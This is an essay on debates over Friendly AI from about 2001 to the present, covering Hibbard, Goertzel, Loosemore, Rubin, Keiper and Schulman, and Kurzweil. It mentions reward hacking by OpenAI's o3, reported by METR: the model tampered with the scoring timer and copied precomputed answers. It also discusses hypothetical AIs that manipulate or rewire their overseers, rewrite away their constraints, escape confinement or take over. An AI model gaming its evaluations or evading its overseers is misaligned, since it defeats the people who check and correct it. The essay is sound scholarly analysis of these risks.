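Yudkowsky made Hibbard's 2001 proposal his main example of technical failure. He had tried out the objection in May 2003 on SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity. He wrote there that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy a machine rewarded for human expressions of happiness, according to Hibbard (2003), who quotes him in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. By 2006 the mannequins had become smiling faces, and the argument ran as follows:

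1. Engineers train a neural network on pictures of smiling and frowning people until it sorts new pictures correctly.
2. They build the trained network into a more powerful AI as its measure of success.
3. While the AI is weak, it can get more smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves well.
4. It becomes superintelligent and acquires nanotechnology of its own.
5. It can now make molecule-sized pictures of smiling faces. The engineers never showed the network such a picture, so they never taught it to reject one, and it may count them all as smiles.
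6. The AI fills the galaxy with them. Its makers frown, but their frowns weigh almost nothing against so many smiles.

Hibbard thought this absurd. He had already pointed out an inconsistency in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in his 2005 critique. In that paper, Yudkowsky mocks machines that rely on human expressions, yet he expects his own system to recognise human screams and doesn't explain why it would succeed where others fail. In his public reply to the draft chapter, Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one kind of neural network. He argued that reinforcement learning only separates a system's motives from its means of achieving them, which many different algorithms can do, so the failure of the army's tank detector proved nothing about his proposal. He also found the example self-contradictory because it needs an AI intelligent enough to control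 the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny drawing from a human face.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued by email in June 2006. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) asked Yudkowsky to choose between two claims. If he meant that reinforcement learning could never produce intelligence, he should quote Eric Baum, who defended that approach in his book *What is Thought?*, rather than Hibbard. If he meant that it could produce intelligence but never friendliness, he should test that claim against a strong design. Hibbard offered a design in which the machine recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and keeps relearning how to do so as people change. He now rejected the hard-wired version.

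Yudkowsky (2006), replying under the same heading, accepted that a superintelligence could tell a tiny picture from a human face, as any program can by comparing pixels. But he argued that whether both belong in the rewarded category depends on what the person who labelled the training pictures had in mind, not on the pixels, and many different rules fit the same labels. The network that learned to recognise clouds instead of tanks would have been a success if the army had wanted a weather detector. A neural network the size of a planet, given the same photographs, would have failed in the same way. He thought the 2004 design had the same flaw, since the machine could build tiny loudspeakers that played sounds of agreement.

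Hibbard (2006) replied in a further email that people agree on most classifications, and that this is how they understand one another. He wrote that people hardly disagree about whether a molecular smiley face is a human being, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify as people do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them.

Yudkowsky's argument works against the 2001 design. A hard-wired recogniser doesn't improve when the rest of the machine does, so the example contains no contradiction. The planning part of the machine may correctly classify the tiny pictures as not people while the reward part still counts them. The 2004 design largely avoids this problem because its recogniser keeps learning, but it has other weaknesses. The recogniser takes its corrections from the people it currently recognises, so a mistake about who counts as a person also affects who can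 correct the mistake. And a machine can win people's agreement either by being right or by controlling them.

Hibbard later worked on the danger that a machine would manipulate people's values. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) proposes that the machine should judge future states of the world by the values people hold now. If it altered people so that they approved of whatever it did, their new approval would not count. He still thought ethical behaviour difficult to prove, and suggested estimating the probability of failure and making it as small as possible.

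Hibbard had reason to feel badly treated by the chapter, which criticised a 2001 design he had given up. In an earlier email of the exchange, Yudkowsky (2006) explains that the book's editors wanted him to quote particular people. Most researchers with similar ideas had voiced them only in conversation or on mailing lists, whereas Hibbard had published his. Hibbard asked him to quote the 2004 paper instead, but Yudkowsky found nothing in it that would be as clear to an outside reader. He added a footnote linking to Hibbard's reply. Yudkowsky had also given up his own 2001 design, and he admitted in the same exchange that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct.

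### Who chooses the machine's values

Hibbard thought the political problem was larger than the technical one. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argues that individual researchers may have the breakthrough ideas, but that the most powerful AI will run on $5 billion computers owned by wealthy organisations rather than on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. In his view, the owners will choose its values, with corporations choosing profit and governments choosing political and military power. He argues that only a strong public movement could force them to do otherwise, through regulation and an agency to enforce it.

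*Creating Friendly AI* had dismissed regulation. Yudkowsky expected any rules Congress adopted to be completely unworkable, and he trusted the most advanced projects to attract the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to solve the problem. Hibbard answered that history shows the danger of relying on anyone's good intentions. He also noticed that the guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a corporation could follow the guidelines exactly and still build a machine that served only the corporation.

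Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would make a safe Singularity more likely. Hibbard (2003, reply of 29 May) said that his case rested on how probable unsafe AI would be without regulation, though he did draft a regulation when the institute asked for one. Goertzel thought the key division was between people who expected one project to take off suddenly after a radical insight and people who expected AI to arrive gradually (quoted in Hibbard 2003, reply of 26 May). This explains much of the disagreement, because a program's design matters far more than the law if a small team makes it superintelligent before anyone else notices, while owners and governments have plenty of time to step in if the process takes years.

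In 2005 Hibbard wrote that he did not believe the institute could build true AI before Google, IBM or the US Department of Defense, and he thought the government would seize the project if it did. He cited George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977 and received a secrecy order and a threat of prison. Hibbard also expected that humanity's extrapolated wishes would not converge, in which case Yudkowsky's machine would not act and others would be free to build one with fewer safeguards.

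Hibbard's other objection in 2005 was mathematical. The institute hoped to prove that an AI's goal would stay the same as the AI changed itself. Hibbard replied that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent and sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove some truths. The objection fails as it stands, because the theorem does not show that this particular truth is one of them. But it pointed towards a real difficulty, which researchers at MIRI described in 2013. Löb's theorem, which is closely related to Gödel's, obstructs an AI that tries to prove the safety of successors that reason as powerfully as it does.

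The tone had improved by 2012, when Muehlhauser and Hibbard exchanged messages from April to July (*Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, 2012). Hibbard argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. He compared values to language. Linguists had spent generations writing down rules, but programs based on those rules worked poorly, while programs that learned statistically from large amounts of real speech and writing worked better. He expected statistical learning to work better for values too.

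Muehlhauser agreed that a superintelligence could learn human values, but said that "capability does not imply motivation". He thought that making the first superintelligence learn and pursue those values would be like making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. Hibbard answered that every reasonable person considers human extinction the worst outcome, so a range of imperfect methods for combining people's values would still rule it out. Muehlhauser replied that many people think some fates are worse than death, and that some philosophers would prefer a painless extinction to continued suffering. Avoiding extinction also doesn't guarantee much, since a machine might keep people alive in zoos or on drips.

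The dialogue ended without agreement. Hibbard attributed the difference to intuition and said he would have published a solution to the technical problem if he could prove one. He remained more worried about an AI that understood its rich and powerful owners very well and dominated everyone else on their behalf.

### Goertzel's better odds

Goertzel had more practical experience of trying to build AGI than Yudkowsky. He led OpenCog, an open-source project, and used it for examples when he wrote about safety. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) give several reasons for doubting that anyone will prove an AI Friendly. The proof would need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also need a formal definition of Friendliness, and moral philosophers have long struggled to formalise morality. If the result depended on the AI's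 surroundings, the proof would also have to describe the physical world, and physics does not yet have a complete and consistent theory of it. They add that certainty about beings far more intelligent than people seems implausible on its face.

The argument about physics is a strong objection to a guarantee that an AI will always do good in the world. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's 2006 idea of verifying each change to the AI's code, since engineers verify chips without describing the universe. The difficulty of defining Friendliness is more serious. It applies even when the aim is only to improve the odds, because builders still have to know which outcomes to make more likely.

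Goertzel and Pitt's nine methods mostly concern how people teach an AGI and whom it interacts with. The two researchers would give it the ability to acquire ethical knowledge, then teach it through rich interaction suited to its stage of development. It should have a stable hierarchy of goals, and its first rounds of self-improvement should go slowly, with people closely involved. They would link it tightly to the "Global Brain", the combined intelligence of people and computers on a network. They would also encourage people with opposing views to build a consensus, and create a mutually supportive community of AGIs. Finally, they advise researchers to develop AGI software and ethical theory together, and to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

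That last piece of advice was the furthest from the institute's. Goertzel and Pitt argued that technical infrastructure keeps accumulating, so if careful builders wait, people who care little about ethics will eventually be able to build AGI by brute force. Muehlhauser and Bostrom feared a similar surplus of cheap computing power, but argued that it was a reason to start safety research early. Goertzel and Pitt's conclusion follows only if early builders learn enough ethics along the way and their progress doesn't help careless builders catch up.

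They apply the same openness to the code. They distrust "self-appointed elite groups that claim that they know what's best for everyone", even saintly ones, because members defect and governments or rivals take over. Outsiders can also find faults in a design they can read. They concede that terrorists could copy an open project, but note that terrorist groups have so far made little use of dangerous technology that is already public. They admit that nobody can weigh these considerations rigorously.

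Unlike Hibbard, they have little faith in governments. They imagine an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that human-level AI is near. Before it, they argue, a ban would mean giving up useful products such as search engines and trading systems, since nobody can draw a clear line between those and early AGI. After it, the benefits would be too obvious for a ban, some countries would press on, and a secret AI project is harder to detect than a nuclear test.

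Goertzel also had an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition. Goertzel and Pitt explain the difference using the example of Bob Jones, who often feels a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be non-violent. Yudkowsky's method ignores the desire because it conflicts with Bob's aspiration. Goertzel's method, which he came to call coherent blended volition, ignores it because it is presumably rare and doesn't fit into a compact, consistent set of values close to those that humanity holds. The people whose views go into the blend also have to agree that enough of their own has survived. This makes the machine's task easier, since it needn't work out what everyone would want if they were wiser, but it gives less protection against mistakes that nearly everyone shares. If Bostrom and Yudkowsky's Archimedes had blended the values of ancient Greece, he would probably have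 kept slavery.

In his contribution to the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* symposium, Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", an AGI only somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to a worldwide surveillance system and many robots. It would prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its mission, and so delay the Singularity until people understood it better. Goertzel wanted it to be strongly inhibited from changing its goals or quickly raising its own intelligence, and obliged to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

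This fits badly with the paper he wrote with Pitt. A nanny policing the whole planet would concentrate power far more than any closed research group could. Its goals would also have to stay fixed for up to two centuries in a machine that people could not overrule. That is close to the guarantee Goertzel thought unattainable. The nanny's limited intelligence makes the task easier, but mistakes would be just as hard to correct.

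### Loosemore's incoherent nanny

Hibbard and Goertzel accepted that a badly designed AI might be a catastrophe. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, a paper for an AAAI symposium, Loosemore (2014) argues that the best-known catastrophe scenarios make no sense. His title comes from a *New Yorker* article by the psychologist Gary Marcus, who imagined a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure that puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore groups this with Muehlhauser's similar story of people sitting happily in jars and with Yudkowsky's example of smiling faces.

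Loosemore writes that most people would question the sanity of a person who proposed to make humanity happy by rewiring everyone's brain against their will, and he finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent if it proposes the same thing. The machine would know that its abstract concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it has to cut its reasoning short for lack of time. So when its programmers protest that this can't be what they meant, it has every reason to suspect a mistake. Such stories require the machine to answer "I don't care". Loosemore calls the assumption behind that answer the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, and he thinks no intelligent system could hold it alongside what it knows about its own errors. He argues that a machine with this flaw would probably notice the contradiction and modify itself to be safe.

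He blames the stories on a picture of AI in which a machine reasons with explicit statements and maximises a utility function. He prefers a design he calls swarm relaxation, in which very many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. The machine's motives work in the same way as its thoughts, so happiness is not defined in a single line of code where one mistake could ruin everything. He says that there are no working examples of human-level AI of the logical type, while the roughly seven billion people alive are working examples of the swarm type.

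The usual reply, which Muehlhauser had given Hibbard, is that the machine need not think itself infallible. It can believe the programmers and correctly conclude that they made a mistake when they wrote its goal, but if that goal is to maximise pleasure, their mistake is no reason to stop. A reader on LessWrong agreed with Loosemore that the doctrine was crazy, but said that neither Yudkowsky nor Muehlhauser held it. Loosemore answered in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* that Omohundro had accepted without hesitation at the workshop that the doctrine was implicit in the kinds of AI they were discussing.

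The reply is right about the logic. A machine that aims for accurate beliefs has a reason to correct a false one, because it conflicts with the evidence. But a goal that its makers regret conflicts only with their wishes, so the machine will correct it only if it already cares about those wishes. This difference also undermines Loosemore's prediction that an unsafe machine would repair itself. Writers close to the institute added that a superintelligence might understand friendliness better than its programmers do, but they have to write the first version before there is a superintelligence to advise them.

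Loosemore had a better argument about checking with the programmers. Yudkowsky had called it an "extremely good idea" for an AI to compare its goals with its programmers' intentions, but warned that an AI told to maximise their satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI instructed to ask first would rewire them before asking. Yudkowsky was describing a machine that values its programmers' satisfaction, which gives it a motive to tamper with them. Loosemore had in mind a machine that must get permission before it acts, so tampering would break its rule. Loosemore's instruction is clearly safer, although someone still has to teach the machine that permission gained through a misleading question doesn't count.

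His seven billion examples support him less than he supposed. People use context flexibly and rarely take an order to absurd extremes, but this doesn't stop them from knowingly doing things that others beg them not to do.

### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Hibbard's prediction about knowledge came true. Language models learned in detail what people value from enormous amounts of human writing, as he had suggested in 2012. The usual way of training them to be helpful also resembles his 2001 plan. People compare a model's answers, and engineers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer and use its predictions as the reward.

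In 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could usually tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. Matthew Barnett argued in a LessWrong post that year, *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*, that this should change minds at MIRI. He thought MIRI's earlier writings had presented getting a machine to do this as a large part of the problem, since nobody knew how to write down a function that captured human values. In his view, GPT-4 was close to such a function and had arrived well before superintelligence. Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand what people want, and that the difficulty was to make it care.

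The older texts partly support each account. Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2006 that a superintelligence could distinguish smiling people from tiny pictures, and Muehlhauser separated capability from motivation in 2012, so MIRI did not invent the distinction after the fact. But Muehlhauser and Helm had also argued that a rule against harming humans would need exact definitions that nobody had. Engineers no longer need to write those definitions by hand, which strengthens Hibbard's side.

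The evidence favours Muehlhauser's reply on the separate question of whether a model acts on what it knows. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation group METR described models that cheated on programming tasks. When asked to make a program run faster, OpenAI's o3 model found the answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it as its own, and interfered with the timer. METR asked the model ten times whether the user intended this kind of solution, and it answered no every time. Newer models still cheat on some tasks.

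Loosemore's charge of incoherence doesn't apply to a model like this, because it has not misunderstood what its makers wanted. Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces is a closer match, because there too the AI can tell the difference but its measure of success counts the wrong thing. Training rewarded o3 for high scores, and it learned to get them. Hibbard had said in 2001 that a learning machine's behaviour would follow from what its makers chose to reward.

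## Critics who held that no machine could be guaranteed friendly

Unlike Hibbard, Goertzel and Loosemore, who thought Yudkowsky had chosen the wrong design, some critics thought no design could do what he wanted. In summer 2011 *The New Atlantis*, an American journal about technology and society, published two essays on Friendly AI. The first was *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility*, by the political scientist Charles Rubin. The journal's editors, Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, responded with *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence*, which supported and extended Rubin's argument. Schulman stated their conclusion most bluntly on a *New Atlantis* blog, where he called it "a technical impossibility" to guarantee that a sentient, autonomous being will act friendly.

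### Who would teach the machine

Rubin worked mainly from the 2001 monograph *Creating Friendly AI*. Its FAQ includes the question "Who are you to decide what 'Friendliness' is?" Yudkowsky's answer starts from a minimum that everyone accepts, that an AI should not destroy humanity. Rubin grants the consensus but points out that it won't guide a machine's everyday decisions. For those, Yudkowsky wanted the machine to learn by asking its programmers about real and hypothetical cases. Rubin asks what qualifies programmers to teach morality, since they are as unlikely as anyone else to have taken a course in ethics. A wider team will need "diverse perspectives" to have any academic credibility. Either way, the machine inherits the moral disagreements that made the problem hard.

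Rubin thinks the moral standard of an average person is too low for a machine with so much power over human lives. But if the machine's moral judgement is better than people's, some of its actions will look wrong to them. They could inspect its reasoning, but a single life-or-death decision might take several human lifetimes to follow, and a person who followed every step might still disagree. An act that seemed cruel could be a malfunction or "tough love", and people would be like children trying to judge an adult. Rubin concludes that they could have only "mere faith" in the machine's good intentions. He finds this ironic in materialists, who have traditionally refused to trust in God's benevolence because the world looks so imperfect.

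Yudkowsky's chapter in the volume by Eden and colleagues partly answers Rubin's objection that checking the machine's calculations would take several lifetimes. He imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. The makers of an AI could likewise be sure of the outcome without following its calculations. The analogy is limited, however, because a passenger can recognise an airport, whereas nobody has seen the morally better world that Rubin's machine is supposed to bring about, so people might not recognise it.

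People already trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow. A patient who accepts painful treatment because the doctor's earlier patients recovered is relying on a record, which is more than faith. An AI could also build up a record in small matters where people can judge the results. But Yudkowsky could not have relied much on such a record, because he had warned that an AI may behave well only while its programmers are smarter than it is. He wanted its makers to understand the design well enough not to depend on its record, and if they don't, Rubin's word "faith" is fair.

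### The robots of *R.U.R.*

Rubin also asks why people want such machines, and takes his answer from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in 1921. He finds five ideas of a friendly robot in the play. The factory's engineers want a worker that obeys without reward or discontent, so they leave out whatever has no use in labour, including pain. The robots then damage themselves, and the head of research has to work on restoring pain. Harry Domin, the director, wants robots to make goods so plentiful that nobody has to work again. The bookkeeper just wants to meet demand. Helena Glory, a visitor who marries Domin, wants robots and people to be equals, and gets the researcher to make a few hundred robots more like humans. One of these starts the rebellion that kills everyone except a builder called Alquist. The fifth idea comes from Alquist, when he sees two robots in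 love, each begging to be dissected in place of the other.

Most of these motives are kind, and together they bring about the massacre. Rubin thinks the rebellion only reveals a dependence that would have existed even if the robots had worked perfectly. By the time the rebellion starts, people no longer work or even reach for their food, and women have stopped having children. He describes the moral machine as "a safe slave", and argues that the better it works, the more people will depend on it and in fact be subject to it. He doubts that making robots more responsible so that people can be less responsible will do any good.

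Rubin's objection, much like Sparrow's later one, is to success itself, and it gives no reason to think success is impossible. An AI that followed people's considered wishes would have to leave them plenty to do if they wished to do things for themselves. Rubin could answer that a life of ease changes what people wish for, as it does in the play. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal would then need a rule for whether to count the wishes people had before they grew dependent or the ones they had afterwards.

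### The babysitter and the gunman

Keiper and Schulman argue that to be certain a robot will behave ethically, its makers would first have to know which ethical system is best and largely agree on it. They say this would require solving ethics, which probably means solving philosophy, which in turn requires a complete theory of everything. They test the idea on two cases, using Yudkowsky's 2001 rule that an AI should grant requests and neither cause nor allow involuntary harm. They find this rule almost identical to Asimov's first two laws.

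In the first case, a busy couple leave a friendly robot to look after their young children, and one child asks for a bowl of ice cream. The robot must weigh this apparently harmless request against the risks of fat and sugar, but it also knows that children can eat too little fat. The child may have already eaten dinner, or may be so sad that only ice cream will help. A recent study may suggest that chemicals in some dairy products interfere with children's development. If the child simply starts eating, the robot must decide whether to intervene and how much force to use. Keiper and Schulman say that before the robot could guarantee the child's wellbeing, it would have to settle open questions in medicine, child psychology, parenting and law, among other fields. The decision is harder if the child wants to climb a tree, since taking physical risks may be vital to growing up.

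Human babysitters face the same unknowns. Parents expect them to use common sense, follow the rules of the house and call when in doubt, not to answer questions about dairy chemicals. Keiper and Schulman ask for a guarantee about results, which no one can give while medical knowledge is incomplete. The guarantee Chalmers found in Yudkowsky's chapter covered only a system's values, so a robot could have the guaranteed values and still make the wrong decision about the ice cream.

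In a harder case, one person is squeezing the trigger of a gun held to another's head. An armed robot has a split second to act and can intervene only by shooting. If it shoots, it causes a death, and if it doesn't, it allows one, so either choice violates its definition of friendliness. Keiper and Schulman then add that the gunman may be a police officer, or may claim that the victim is about to harm others. The victim may be a brilliant scientist who has clearly gone mad and says he has found a cure for cancer, but has told nobody what it is.

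A better-informed robot might know whether the victim really threatens anyone, which would make its decision easier. But in the scientist's case, even a robot certain that the cure existed would have to decide how much the lives it might save should count. The example is therefore a good argument against a list of absolute prohibitions, which leaves the robot with no permitted action. Yudkowsky had also rejected such lists. A robot that instead weighs one harm against another needs weights, and Keiper and Schulman ask where these will come from.

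### Values that calculation cannot supply

Keiper and Schulman argue that calculation helps only someone who already knows what the outcomes are worth. More computing power will improve a robot's predictions but not its valuations. People disagree about what outcomes are worth, especially when every option is bad or when they can have only one of several good ones. Keiper and Schulman consider such dilemmas part of the life of any moral being, and they expect moral reasoning to remain "essential but unfinished". In their view, Friendly AI theorists have ignored the hard questions of ethics while believing they had found a way around them.

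Yudkowsky had seen this difficulty, and answered that programmers should give an AI ends and not means. In his chapter in the volume by Eden and colleagues, he illustrates this with chess and the communist AI. The programmer of a machine like Deep Blue writes a search for winning moves, not the moves themselves. Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same approach to ethics. Programmers would specify how to work out people's considered wishes, but not the results. They would not have to solve ethics first, so Keiper and Schulman's opening step does not follow.

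Ethics, however, has no universally accepted rules like those that determine who has won a chess game. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on the extrapolation procedure instead, and choosing that procedure is a moral decision. Someone must decide whether strong feelings count for more than weak ones, and which changes make a person wiser rather than just different. A believer and an atheist might disagree about whether losing one's faith counts as an improvement, and no amount of data about either of them will settle it. Even if everyone agreed on a procedure, it might produce no common answer, as Hibbard had warned.

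Disagreement about values is the objection in the two essays that Yudkowsky's replies do least to answer. No one could guarantee that a machine will always do what is right, because people would dispute whether it had. The disagreement matters less to a guarantee against the worst outcomes because, as Rubin concedes, nearly everyone rejects an apocalypse.

One reader of The New Atlantis's blog thought the problem was old. Thomas Hobbes described the state as an artificial person in *Leviathan*, and the reader noted that nobody has yet solved the problem of keeping governments friendly. People have still found constitutions worth writing. They put up with laws they think wrong partly because they can hope to change them at the next election. An AI too powerful for anyone to correct would take away that hope, so disagreement about its goals is more serious than disagreement about a law.

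### Autonomy and the power to rewrite oneself

Rubin sees a contradiction in the machines that Wallach and Allen hope for, which must be autonomous yet unable to make wrong choices. He thinks the machines can't meet both requirements, and sees no reason to assume that autonomy is the one they will lack. A more technical version of this objection is that an AI able to edit its own code can delete any constraint its makers put there.

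Yudkowsky had answered the technical form of the objection in his 2006 draft by saying that he would never knowingly take a pill that would make him enjoy murder. The same reply works against Rubin. A decent person could poison a neighbour but will not, and nobody thinks this makes them less free than a murderer. The makers of a moral machine need to give it a settled character, which doesn't require taking away its ability to choose.

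A settled character could still change by accident, so Yudkowsky suggested checking each change by formal proof, as chip engineers do. A person picks the intermediate steps, one program builds a formal proof from step to step, and a simpler program checks every line. Software alone would have too many possible steps to search, and a person alone would make mistakes, whereas a machine-checked proof with ten billion steps is as reliable as one with ten. Yudkowsky thought an advanced AI might combine the person's ability to choose steps with the software's accuracy. Such a proof could answer the objection about rewriting by showing that a goal had stayed the same, but it could not settle the disagreement about values, because it could not show that the goal had been good in the first place.

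He also objected to the word "impossible". He argued that calling Friendly AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, and a single success would refute it, as the first aeroplane refuted the people who said heavy machines could not fly. He added that benevolent minds can exist, because some humans are nice and wish they were nicer. Keiper and Schulman could accept this, since they deny only that anyone can guarantee a benevolent mind, and nice people do sometimes turn cruel. But their argument has much less force against those who never asked for a guarantee. Goertzel and Pitt, for example, doubted for their own reasons that one was possible, and still looked for ways to improve the odds.

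### Longings

Keiper and Schulman's last argument comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that only living things have needs, because only they must keep renewing themselves to stay alive. Hunger, fear and love turn the objects around an animal into goals. A machine has no such longings, so Keiper and Schulman conclude that it could not sympathise with human longings, however rational it was. They write that a being without longings much like ours "cannot be our friend". They doubt that Goertzel's AI Nanny, even if it granted people liberty, could understand why people long for it.

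The critics may be right about friendship, but a Friendly AI in Yudkowsky's sense does not require it. The claim about understanding looks weaker now, because language models describe and predict human longings in great detail without ever having been hungry or homesick. Jonas might have denied that this is real comprehension, but a machine that correctly predicts what will make people miserable has enough information to avoid it, provided it has some reason to, and programmers can supply that reason without giving the machine a metabolism.

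Human longings would not make a machine safe either. Rubin's essay supports this with Čapek's robots, which become dangerous after the researcher makes some of them more human. Their leader, Damon, tells the last survivor, "You have to kill and rule if you want to be like people."

### Faith in the Singularity

Two chapters in the volume by Eden and colleagues discuss the Singularity in the language of faith. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot writes mainly about uploading and immortality, but one remark bears on Friendly AI. Moravec and Tipler had predicted that vast artificial minds would bring the dead back as simulations, and Tipler thought they would probably do it out of a sense of obligation to humanity. Proudfoot replies that such minds may feel no more obligation to people than people feel to millipedes, and that guessing at their wishes is as much a matter of faith as guessing at God's.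 Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint about general predictions of what "AIs" will do.

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argue that belief in the Singularity is fideistic, meaning that it rests on little or no evidence. They compare the arrival of superintelligent machines with the Resurrection, since both are momentous, unseen and far away in time. They allow a century for the machines to arrive, though Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. They then assess the premises of Good's argument, in the version Chalmers gave it, on a scale devised by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Its midpoint is "counterbalanced", where a rational person would not bet either way. Above that come "probable", "beyond reasonable doubt", "evident" and "certain". Believers escape the charge of fideism only if every premise is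 at least probable.

Bringsjord and colleagues first question the premise that people will build AI as intelligent as themselves. Mathematicians have described imaginary machines that complete infinitely many steps and so solve problems no ordinary computer can. If human minds worked like this, while AI and the process of building it stayed within the limits of ordinary computers, AI could never reach the human level. This scenario contains no contradiction, so the premise is not certain. Bringsjord and colleagues say that it isn't beyond reasonable doubt either.

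Anissimov replied that he saw no basis for supposing that people compute in this way. Decades of cognitive science suggest that they don't, and he compared the idea to the belief in an immaterial soul. His reply leaves the premise uncertain, because a consistent story in which it is false is enough to show that it isn't certain. But a story must be more than consistent to raise a reasonable doubt, which is why jurors don't acquit a defendant because an unknown identical twin might conceivably have committed the crime.

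Bringsjord and colleagues also saw nothing in the AI of 2012 to suggest that human-level machines were coming. They wrote that a sharp toddler could converse far better than any computer, and that no machine could take a mathematical description of an arbitrary function and write a program to compute it, even for functions simple enough for an introductory class. Vinge replied that the programming test sounded feasible with the computers of the day. Language models now write far harder programs than those and converse better than any toddler, so this part of the argument no longer holds.

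The premises might still have been merely probable. Bringsjord and colleagues pointed to the slow progress since Aristotle first tried to formalise reasoning, and conceded that this "isn't much of an argument". Their main complaint was that nobody had explained what a machine more intelligent than people would have that people lack. They did not think speed was enough. A known procedure plays perfect chess on fast enough hardware, and aliens who merely had that hardware would not impress them.

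Vinge agreed that the software of 2012, run very fast, would be an absurd candidate for superintelligence. He thought the difficult step was getting a machine to the human level, for which Turing's test was a moderately good criterion. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a machine that passed the test and then ran much faster, and he expected real superintelligence to go well beyond that. Weak superhumanity gives Bringsjord and colleagues at least a minimum for the definite difference they asked for.

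Vinge also questioned the standards of evidence used by Bringsjord and colleagues. He wrote that pure reason is not much use outside mathematics and that nobody can run experiments on the future, so planners consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He did not mind if some of the people involved had a little faith, because inventors without any would fail less often but also invent less. Bringsjord and colleagues also cited Chalmers's article without discussing his arguments from brain simulation and evolution, the obvious place to look for evidence that the first premise is at least probable.

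Their criticism applies to people who are sure superintelligence is coming. It is much weaker against Yudkowsky and Chalmers, who both thought the possibility was reason enough to prepare.

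## Friendly AI in popular science and journalism

General readers were more likely to encounter Friendly AI in popular books than in philosophy journals. An early opportunity was *The Singularity Is Near*, a 2005 bestseller by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He expected people to merge with their machines and thought the Singularity would arrive around 2045. Kurzweil is a borderline outsider because, according to Scientific American (2010), he also served as a director of the Singularity Institute.

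### Kurzweil's trust in the market

Kurzweil discusses Friendly AI in a chapter on the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He proposes concrete defences against the first two. For example, engineers could design tiny self-replicating machines that cannot copy themselves without a code from a secure central server, whose operators could stop an outbreak by refusing to send it. He also suggests an artificial immune system of defensive machines, and he had asked Congress to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defensive technologies.

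Kurzweil admits that a code server would be useless against strong AI, his term for AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. It works only because the machines are too stupid to get around it. He says Yudkowsky has extensively analysed the designs and ethical rules that might keep an AI friendly once it can change itself. He also repeats Yudkowsky's warning that nobody can recall such an AI, so its makers have to get it right the first time. Kurzweil describes the aim fairly but gives no details of the method. He calls such proposals useful for discussion and says that nobody can yet devise a strategy that guarantees an AI will have human values.

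Kurzweil relies on society instead. He wants AI to develop in small steps in an open market, where customers have to accept each one. He also expects people to build AI into their own bodies and brains, so that "it will reflect our values because it will be us". Meanwhile, he thinks people should promote liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge, though he concedes that this sounds vague.

Kurzweil thus agreed with Yudkowsky that people could not control a hostile superintelligence, but he stayed optimistic because he did not expect one separate from humans. If people merge with their machines first, they have less need of a machine that is friendly to them. If a separate machine comes first, his chapter proposes little that would protect them. The market would not necessarily help, because customers reject products that visibly fail but would buy the kind of AI that worried Yudkowsky,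 which behaves well until it is too powerful to stop.

In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) praised the book but found it puzzling that Kurzweil's main section on dangers left AI out. Kurzweil wrote that AI would be "us", and Hibbard replied that "us" would at first mean the wealthy and powerful. He added that the same argument would justify leaving nuclear weapons unregulated, since people build and control those too. He also noted that Kurzweil did not favour openness for every dangerous technology. That same month, Kurzweil and Bill Joy had argued in *The New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

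Kurzweil claimed that a greater intelligence will always get around the precautions of a lesser one. This is a good argument against relying on confinement, but Hibbard's best point was that a machine that does not want to get around its precautions has no reason to try. Yudkowsky agreed with him on this, though they disagreed on other things.

### Hall's virtuous machines

J. Storrs Hall was even more hopeful than Kurzweil about what machines would want. The Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, put online *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI* (2007). The chapter describes the Singularity Institute as a reasonably well-funded think tank that worries about self-improving AIs. It mentions Yudkowsky only as one of several people who suggest that AIs would lack humanity's baser instincts and so need no moral restraints. It does not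 use the term Friendly AI.

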